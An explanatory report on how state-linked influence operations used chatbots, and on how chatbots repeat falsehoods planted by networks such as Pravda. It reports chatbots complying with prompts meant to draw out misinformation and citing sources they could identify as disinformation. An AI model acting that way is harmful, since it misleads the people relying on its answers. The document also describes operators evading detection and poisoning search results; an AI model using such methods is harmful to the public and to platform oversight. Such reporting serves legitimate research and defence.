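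Nimmo's Breakout Scale ranks an operation by how far its content spreads. An investigator works out where the operators first posted something, then looks for breakouts, when people outside the operation pass it on to a new audience. Nimmo's examples all date from before chatbots.

| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Polish network's 15,000 tweets attacking protesters in 2017, which died out within hours |
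| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout | Spamouflage, whose posts on three platforms drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | QAnon before the mainstream press reported on it |
| 4 | Mainstream media | An Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup preparations, which Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent figures | The Democratic Party emails that Russia stole in 2016, once WikiLeaks offered to publish them |
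| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The same emails, once they had led the party's chair to resign |

An operation can move down the scale as well as up. The Internet Research Agency had little breakout in 2014, reached the top of the scale in late 2016, and by October 2019 was active on only one platform, with limited breakout.

A high category indicates potential impact and doesn't show that anyone changed their opinion. One report in a mainstream newspaper puts an operation in Category 4, even if hardly anyone reads it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* adds that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but is limited for those that don't depend on wide exposure. An operation meant to frighten one dissident into silence could succeed completely and still be in Category 1.

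### The refusals that exposed fox8

Chatbots often begin a refusal with a stock phrase. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for one such phrase, "as an AI language model", and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it between October 2022 and April 2023. Most seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers, but some kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news, which was unconnected to the real news outlet at fox8.com. They found 1,140 accounts that linked to these sites and named the network after fox8.

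The operator apparently used ChatGPT to write tweets and replies that promoted the three sites. The accounts also pushed cryptocurrency and used stolen selfies to look like real people. Yang and Menczer sorted 1,205 tweets in which the accounts had revealed that a chatbot was writing for them:

| What had prompted the tweet | Share |
|---|---|
| A request for harmful, hateful or negative content | 81.3% |
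| A request the model couldn't carry out, such as browsing Twitter | 12.3% |
| Another forbidden request, such as one for investment advice | 4.1% |
| A request for positive content | 2.0% |

Most of these tweets were refusals rather than model errors, and the operator's mistake was to publish them without reading them. A simple automated search for the stock phrase would have caught them.

The accounts had posted about 150 tweets each, or some 170,000 in total, so roughly one tweet in 140 revealed the use of AI. That is close to the 1% failure rate in the GPT-3 paper's example of a disinformation bot. The rate for the whole network was probably lower, because the search could find only accounts that had posted at least one such tweet.

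Without those slips, Yang and Menczer might never have found the network. Botometer, a tool for spotting automated accounts, rated almost all the bots as human. GPTZero, a detector of machine-written text, gave near-zero scores even to the refusals. OpenAI's own detector did better on the known bots, but when Yang and Menczer tried it on 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, it flagged 815. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious.

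Yang and Menczer didn't rate fox8 on the Breakout Scale, and they studied it only on Twitter. The accounts had an average of 74 followers, about 14 of which were other bots in the network. Flawless writing would have hidden the network from this search, but the accounts would still have averaged only about 60 followers from outside it.

### A propaganda site that doubled its output

The best independent evidence about the writing in a real operation comes from DCWeekly.org, a news site with ties to Russia. BBC journalists and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a wider propaganda network. For *Generative propaganda*, a team led by Morgan Wack of Clemson examined nearly 23,000 articles the site published before and after its operators began using AI. Output doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its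 Punch*. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports that the articles seemed no less credible or persuasive than before.

If hallucination or topic drift had badly damaged the articles, their credibility should have fallen. But the comparison is with the site's own earlier work, so it shows only that AI did not make the articles worse. The operators may also have changed other things at the same time, such as the subjects they covered.

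An operator whose model gets details wrong can also limit the damage by avoiding specific claims. Casanova, Gadek and colleagues compared 2,646 French articles from the AI-driven campaign known as Storm-1516 or CopyCop with mainstream French journalism. They used measures of vagueness and sentiment, among others, to identify persuasion techniques typical of propaganda.

### Chinese campaigns that few people noticed

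OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users who were probably in China. The first probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its members posed as Americans and wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They also asked ChatGPT for comic strips about the auctions that help set power prices, based on reporting by a genuine regional newspaper. Accounts on X posted the results with links to real news stories.

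The operators had supplied the facts, and OpenAI doesn't mention any invented ones in these posts. The closest thing to a mistake was the hashtag #datacentersuccess, which doesn't fit a complaint about data centres. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model or the operators chose it.

ChatGPT refused the group's requests for inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. It did help with more routine tasks, such as code for logging in to several social media platforms automatically.

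The second group made short comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs and technology policy. Its members often requested comments in bulk, specifying their length and a colloquial tone, and asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. They called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI also linked the group to accounts that falsely claimed hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data, although its models did not appear to have written those posts.

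OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category 1 and found no meaningful breakout for the data-centre campaign either. Most of the tariff posts it identified drew little or no visible reaction. The accounts it checked in the network had few or no followers, and X appeared to have suspended them independently. Since few people saw the posts, the campaigns provide almost no evidence about whether readers would have believed them.

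Both groups also revealed a good deal about themselves to OpenAI by having ChatGPT edit their work reports. The data-centre group's reports set out its aims and its plans for avoiding detection by Facebook.

### A fake institute with copied research

The worst mistakes in one Russian operation came from the parts that didn't use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users in Russia were promoting the International Burke Institute on five platforms, including LinkedIn and Substack. The institute claimed to be an Israel-based community of experts and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among them. It published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that made Russia look good.

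OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Some carried the wrong author's name. One article on migration, co-written by the policy researcher Kate Hooper, appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell. Anyone who looked up Howell could have noticed the mistake, because she is an Australian professor of food chemistry.

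The site's own writing had problems too. One article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans called the coalition the traffic-light coalition because its three parties' colours were red, yellow and green. OpenAI concluded that the phrase probably came from machine translation of a text in a Slavic language. A related Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

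The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts, most of them in English, and told it to remove any sign that the writers were Russian. They were using it to prevent the kind of slip that appeared elsewhere in the operation. OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the website, but OpenAI can rule out only its own models, so another company's software may have produced the bad translation.

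The operators' use of ChatGPT still led to the operation's exposure, because OpenAI first investigated the social media posts and then followed them to the website. The operators had registered the site in February 2025 and spent well over a year filling it, so it would be hard to replace. Typical posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category 3.

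### Two operations that reached further

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation it called Dark Clark and an Iranian one it called Bogus Bylines. Both got false or slanted stories into news outlets.

The Dark Clark operation tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators appeared to control a research group called the Social Research Center through an invented leader, Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre recruited local people who apparently had no idea they were working for Russians. These employees, rather than a language model, seem to have produced much of what the centre published.

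According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes two of the fake recordings, both of which were deliberate falsehoods rather than model errors. In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In the other, released during anti-government protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to shut off the water to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial.

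The stunt with the widest reach required very little writing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority and telling them to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews around the time of the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

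OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category 5 because a politician had responded publicly. It was the first of the 30 operations OpenAI had exposed in two and a half years to get that rating. The company warned against taking the operators' reports at face value, because the operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

Dark Clark's most damaging known mistake was writing those reports in ChatGPT. Darren Linvill of Clemson, who co-wrote *Generative propaganda*, told NPR that the operators were trying to save themselves work and that this helped get them caught.

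The operators of Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and to draft emails offering them to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared under the names of seven invented journalists in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The articles dated from July 2025 to October 2026, so the personas lasted more than a year.

Getting past editors is a hard test for machine-polished writing, because editors have a reason to look for errors. Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to NBC News figures cited by NPR. But one persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before publication. The overall total also includes syndicated copies, so probably fewer than 100 pitches succeeded.

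Linvill said AI had helped the Iranians write English that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years earlier. Public accounts of the case don't mention any outlet rejecting an article because of a hallucinated fact, but they may omit rejected pitches altogether, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

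The published articles often drew few comments or reactions, although one of the outlets had nearly two million followers on Facebook. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew little attention. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2.

### Bad writing or too few readers?

One case suggests that model errors weren't the main reason that campaigns failed, because posts from the same model did much better on some accounts than on others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes how ChatGPT users linked to Rybar, a Russian network, generated batches of content for accounts on X and Telegram. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts.

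Nobody assigned the posts to accounts at random, so the popular accounts may have received the better ones. But the gap is very large for texts that one model produced together, which suggests that an operator with unpopular accounts would gain more from borrowing a popular one than from correcting every error.

Operations also failed in this way before they had language models. Iran tried to influence supporters of the American politician Ron Paul in 2012 and of Scottish independence in 2014, and Nimmo puts both in Category 1. Spamouflage ran hundreds of accounts but got no reaction from outsiders. These operators got the same weak results without AI, so hallucination and topic drift aren't needed to explain such results.

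Results hardly improved when operators first adopted chatbots. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed rated higher than 2. CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* covers a Russian campaign called Doppelganger, as described by analysts at the security company Recorded Future. Its posts each got a handful or so of views at most, despite the number of accounts sharing them. The analysts suspected that AI had written some of the campaign's articles but couldn't confirm it.

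Follower counts can make an operation look more successful than it was. An operation OpenAI named Vague Focus had one X account with 17,000 followers. The account was created in 2014, tweeted for three days under another name, and then posted nothing until 2024. OpenAI thinks the operators probably took over somebody else's account. If so, the followers had never chosen to read the operation's posts.

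The table compares the operations for which OpenAI has given a rating.

| Operation | How it tried to reach people | Category |
|---|---|---|
| First five operations (2024) | Mostly social media posts and comments | 2 or lower |
| Vague Focus | Its own accounts on several platforms | Low 2 |
| Tariff campaign | Comments and cartoons on X | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | A website, social media posts and Telegram channels | Low 3 |
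| Bogus Bylines, comments | Batches of social media comments | 2 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Articles in existing outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Unwitting staff, hoaxes and news coverage | 5 |

The operations that got into news outlets have the highest ratings, partly because mainstream media coverage by definition moves an operation into Category 4. The ratings therefore can't prove that news outlets are the best way to change minds. Bogus Bylines provides a slightly better comparison, because the same operators used the same chatbot for articles and comments, and only the articles got into established outlets. But nobody measured whether the articles or the comments persuaded anyone.

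Good writing can also help with distribution when an editor decides what to publish. The Iranian articles may have reached an outlet's existing readers because they were in fluent English. Better text does little for the reach of a fake account, which can post almost anything.

Some operators may have little reason to care about readers. Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mainly to describe their achievements, and exaggerated some of them. The Chinese tariff group often ordered comments by the batch, and OpenAI thought Bogus Bylines looked like the work of a commercial contractor. A contractor paid per post can earn its fee even if nobody reads the posts. This explanation is a guess, because none of these cases includes a contract.

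### The operations that nobody has caught

Every case here is an operation that somebody detected, and the method of detection affects which mistakes appear in the record. Yang and Menczer searched for refusals, so they could only find networks that posted them. They expected other operators to be less careless, and predicted that bots would stop posting refusals. The same search would miss an operator who has filtered out the stock phrases since 2023.

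OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models. A Russian operation called Stop News returned in 2025, a year after OpenAI first wrote about it. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could see the prompts but could not directly see what happened in the other tools.

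Operators who run open-weight models on their own machines avoid monitoring by AI companies. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The reports described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models. OpenAI learned about this effort only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

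OpenAI is also reporting on its own product, so it has reasons to give low ratings, which suggest that its models do little harm, and to describe refusals, which suggest that its safeguards work. It had a more direct stake in the June cases, because it needs data centres and one of the networks was spreading false claims about OpenAI's security. A report that links criticism of data centres to China could help the company in the debate over them. But OpenAI called that debate legitimate, said that the campaign had not appeared to shift public opinion, and later gave the Russian operation a rating that was unflattering to its product.

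Outsiders can check some of what OpenAI reports. Journalists counted the fake authors' articles, a Peruvian outlet confirmed the school event, and Bolivia's denial is public. But only OpenAI can see the chat logs, so nobody else can verify what the operators asked for, how often the model refused, or how many drafts they threw away. Those records would be the best evidence of how much model errors hindered a real campaign.

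Undiscovered operations could be weaker or stronger than the known ones. Investigators may never notice a campaign that nobody reads, and they may also miss a careful one that hides its origins even as its stories spread. Some operations may not seek human readers at all. For example, networks that publish false stories for chatbots to find and repeat could have an effect even if almost nobody visited their pages.

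## Do public chatbots spread planted falsehoods through their own errors?

Public chatbots sometimes repeat planted falsehoods, so a propagandist can benefit from their errors without using a language model. This happens mostly when someone asks about a story that reliable outlets haven't covered. In early 2025, one team found chatbots repeating Russian false claims in 33% of answers, while another found 5%. The teams asked different questions, tested different chatbots and defined repetition differently.

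### A news network with hardly any readers

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots' answers is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish other people's material. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counts about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries.

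The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Very few people read them. One of the English-language sites averages 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels average 43 followers. The project concluded that the articles were probably meant for AI models rather than people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM: large language model).

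The network is still active. Global Disinformation Index (2026) describes an analysis of 1,799 articles that the network's Estonian branch published over three months, most recently in summer 2026. The articles came from Russian state media, military bloggers and anonymous Telegram channels.

Some of this material has also reached more trusted sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to the network on Wikipedia, about half in the Russian edition and 133 in the English one. Developers train models on Wikipedia, and chatbots often cite it, so a chatbot could repeat a false story without opening a Pravda page.

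### How a false story reaches an answer

A planted story can enter a model's training text, or a chatbot can find it later through a web search. The search route is easier to study because many chatbots list the pages they used.

Suppose a website falsely claims that the company building a town's water plant bribed the mayor. A resident hears the rumour and asks a chatbot, which searches the web. It finds only the original page and two copies of it, so it summarises those three pages as if they were ordinary news.

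Researchers call a gap in reliable coverage a data void. Invented events often lack reliable coverage because reporters seldom write about them unless a rumour becomes popular enough to debunk.

Sadeghi (2025) of NewsGuard, in *AI and Data Voids*, describes a Russian story that several chatbots repeated. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a missile strike in Ukraine had killed a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen. The Danish military said it had no F-16 instructor by that name. A search would have found little else about him, because the name had previously been linked only to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. Sadeghi found that chatbots did much better on the massacre of civilians in Bucha, which news outlets had covered in many languages.

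A chatbot can cite a source even when it can identify that source as unreliable. *Bad Actors are Grooming LLMs to Produce Falsehoods* (Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus, 2025) found that GPT-4o could explain that the Pravda network spreads disinformation, but still cited it in response to five of seven prompts. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, cited the network in response to two of the seven. Seven prompts are too few to estimate a general rate.

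### Where hallucination comes in

Repeating a planted story isn't hallucination, because the model didn't make the story up. A model that summarised every page perfectly would still repeat it. More accurate summaries therefore don't solve the problem unless the model also evaluates its sources.

The two kinds of error often occur together. When Freuden and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the April 2025 missile strikes on the Ukrainian city of Sumy, it cited a Pravda article from October 2024 about earlier strikes there. The article was real, but GPT-4o wrongly treated it as evidence about the April strikes.

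Questions that assume something false are another mixed case. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. There was no ban, but six repeated the claim as fact, often citing Pravda articles. A chatbot could also have made this error without any planted article, by accepting the premise and inventing a reason.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) shows that a false premise in a question can sharply reduce a chatbot's accuracy. In February 2026, researchers tested chatbots on multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news. Four leading models got 88% to 96% right. When the researchers added a small falsehood to each question, Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70% and GPT-5's to 19%. The researchers had invented the falsehoods, so the drop can't have come from propaganda sites. Gemini 3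 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so spotting a falsehood didn't always lead to the right answer.

### The same question, different answers

Randomness in how a model chooses words can give two people contradictory answers to the same question. *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) measured this in October 2023. Four people each put the same 28 questions about Russia's war in Ukraine to three chatbots, starting a new chat every time. The researchers compared the 336 answers with their own expert answers.

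| Chatbot | Fully agreed with the experts | Mentioned the Russian view | Didn't rebut the Russian view when mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | 73% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Perplexity | 64% | 36% | 40% |
| Bing Chat | 56% | 24% | 35% |

Between 27% and 44% of answers therefore fell short. These include partly correct answers and failures to answer, so the range doesn't measure how often the chatbots repeated propaganda. Some of the expert answers were also uncertain. For the number of Russian soldiers killed, the researchers accepted anything from 120,000 to 240,000, while the chatbots gave figures from 34,000 to 300,000.

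Two of the people using Bing Chat got answers that differed in accuracy on 53% of the questions. For two people using Perplexity, the figure was 3%. One person who asked Bard whether Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas region got the answer that it hadn't, while another got the answer that it was a realistic possibility. This inconsistency makes false answers hard to investigate, because someone who checks a complaint by asking the same question may get a correct answer.

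Planted pages probably caused few of these errors, since fewer than 1% of the sources Perplexity cited were directly affiliated with the Kremlin. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may reverse what a source reported by repeating a false claim from an article that debunks it, leaving out the debunking and attributing the claim to a respected outlet such as Reuters.

Answers varied less in a similar test in April 2025. For three of the four chatbots, repeated answers differed in 3% to 4% of cases on whether they supported a false claim. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they differed in 17%. The two tests used different questions, so better models may explain only part of the improvement.

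### NewsGuard's audits

The 33% figure comes from NewsGuard's Pravda audit, which tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. NewsGuard worded each claim in three ways: as a neutral question about whether it was true ("innocent"), as a prompt that took it as true ("leading"), and as an attempt to get the chatbot to produce misinformation ("malign"). Of the 450 responses, about 151 repeated the claim, 82 gave no real answer and 217 debunked it.

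The audit can't show that the Pravda network caused all the false answers. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim, so at least 95 of the answers that repeated a claim had no such link. Two of the chatbots never cited sources, which explains some of these cases. But the network copies its stories from other sources, so a chatbot could have found them there instead.

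NewsGuard also runs regular audits on false claims in the news, not only Russian propaganda. The table includes its Pravda audit for comparison.

| Date | Claims tested | Repeated | No answer | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | In the news | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| March 2025 | Pravda network | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| July 2025 | In the news | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | In the news | 35% | 0% | 65% |
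| January 2026 | In the news | Over 28% | – | – |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the two August audits and attributes the increase in false answers to web search. Chatbots that used to decline questions about recent events now answer them from whatever they find. But they also debunked more claims, so the share of false answers among the questions they answered rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than the near doubling in the title.

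The rates also depend heavily on the claims that NewsGuard chooses. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots repeated 20% of false claims in July 2025 and 35% a month later. The chatbots are unlikely to have become so much worse in a month. The January 2026 audit, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), used only ten claims. Swapping one claim that every chatbot debunks for one that every chatbot repeats would raise its rate by ten percentage points, so the fall from 35% to 28% isn't good evidence of progress.

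How often chatbots give false information also varies widely. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in August 2025, Inflection's chatbot did so in 57% of answers and Perplexity's in 47%. Claude and Gemini had the lowest rates, although Gemini's had risen from 7% to 17% in a year.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem. Four days after publishing its Pravda report, it announced a service that helps AI companies keep such claims out of their chatbots' answers (NewsGuard, 2025). That is a reason to want independent tests, though it doesn't make NewsGuard's figures wrong.

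### A test that found a rate of 5%

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues describe one such test, which they ran in April 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each in Manchester and in Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites.

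Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim, and Gemini gave 14 of them. Thirty-four answers, including some of those 21, cited the Pravda network, but only four used it to support a falsehood. Most of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third treated the Pravda article as one side of conflicting reports. Only one explicitly warned that the Pravda site was a source of disinformation.

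The researchers doubt that hallucination explains the false answers, though they didn't test this directly. Different chatbots supported the same claims, which would be unlikely if each were making things up, and none of them invented web addresses.

### Why the rates differ so much

The choice of chatbots probably explains some of the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues left out Inflection and Perplexity, which had the highest rates in NewsGuard's August audit. They also ran their test after NewsGuard's report had attracted wide attention, so developers may already have fixed some of the problems.

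NewsGuard designed a third of its prompts to elicit misinformation. If chatbots had complied with all of those and answered every other prompt correctly, the total would still have been 33%, so the figure is a poor guide to how they answer neutral questions. But they sometimes got neutral questions wrong too. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots said yes, although the video of the burning was staged.

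*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) measured how a prompt's wording affects which sources chatbots cite, using 300 answers in five languages. The chatbots cited Russian state media or other sources linked to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to requests that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. An answer can cite such a source without repeating a falsehood, but the pattern suggests that people who already believe a claim are more likely to get sources that support it.

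Another difference is that NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a claim with only a warning to be careful, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. This probably explains little of the gap. In an earlier NewsGuard audit of 570 prompts, summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, 152 answers repeated a false claim outright and 29 repeated one with a disclaimer. Leaving out the 29 lowers the rate from 32% to 27%.

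Neither rate measures how many people get false answers, because that also depends on how often users ask about planted stories, which nobody outside the AI companies knows. Stanford HAI reports that about 10% of Americans use chatbots for news at least sometimes. If they asked 100 million news questions in a week and one in 10,000 was about a planted story, chatbots would give 500 false answers at a 5% error rate, or 3,300 at 33%. If only one in a million was, the totals would fall to 5 and 33. How often people ask about planted stories could therefore affect the total much more than which team's error rate is right.

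People also rarely ask about an obscure rumour unless they have already come across it. A chatbot that repeats the rumour usually won't be their first source, but it may convince those who doubted it. A propagandist with few readers therefore benefits less, since the story still has to reach people some other way first.

### Deliberate seeding or gaps in coverage?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that gaps in coverage explain their results better than deliberate seeding. If the Pravda network had influenced chatbots in general, its links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. But of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 were to NewsGuard's very specific questions, 20 were to the researchers' own obscure ones, and none were to the questions about widely debunked claims.

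But the same pattern would appear if seeding succeeded only where reliable coverage was missing, which is how Sadeghi describes it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, so the copying doesn't seem to be aimed at gaps in coverage. Even so, indiscriminate copying will fill some gaps by accident.

The evidence about intent is also indirect. The American Sunlight Project inferred intent from the Pravda network's huge output and tiny readership. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark doesn't establish what the people running the Pravda sites want, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

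Tests without web search offer some evidence about whether seeding works through training. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models* describes a 2026 benchmark on which Claude Fable 5 came first with a score of 95.2. The best model from 2024 scored 73.1, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). A Claude model did the scoring, which may have favoured Anthropic's models, although disinformation experts checked its judgement and models from Nvidia and Alibaba also did well. Newer models have evidently become better at rejecting Russian propaganda despite millions of Pravda articles, but the articles could still have affected what models say about obscure subjects.

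Results in English may not apply to other languages. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims or failed to answer more than half the time in Russian and Chinese. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four open-weight models built from the same base model. When questioned in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users was the worst at resisting Russian disinformation, and the one adapted for Russian users was the best. Maristany de las Casas, by contrast, found that language made little difference to how often chatbots cited Russian state sources.

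### What developers changed

Some developers appear to have blocked the Pravda sites. In May 2025, Sadeghi found that several chatbots no longer cited them but still repeated the same stories from other Russian propaganda sources. By October, only two links in the 300 answers that Maristany de las Casas collected led to Pravda sites. However, ChatGPT cited an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted, which blocking RT's own site wouldn't have prevented.

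Chatbots got better at handling the network's claims. According to NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), they repeated such claims or failed to answer 24% of the time in May, compared with 52% in March. The claims may have differed between the two audits, so blocking and other fixes may not explain all of the improvement.

Other developers remove propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose training text excludes the Pravda network and websites under EU sanctions. This filtering can't protect a chatbot that later finds the same stories through a web search.

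Developers can also make a chatbot decline more questions, though this can block honest ones too. Gemini cited the fewest Russian state sources in the October study and sometimes refused biased or malicious requests about the war.

More reliable coverage should help, since chatbots do best on subjects that many outlets have reported. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports on ten weeks of daily tests in which leading models answered 22 questions, some on contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. None repeated the main false claims behind the most sensitive questions. The models had more trouble with new rumours. Full Fact (2026) found in August that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, in some cases even after the charity had published a fact-check.
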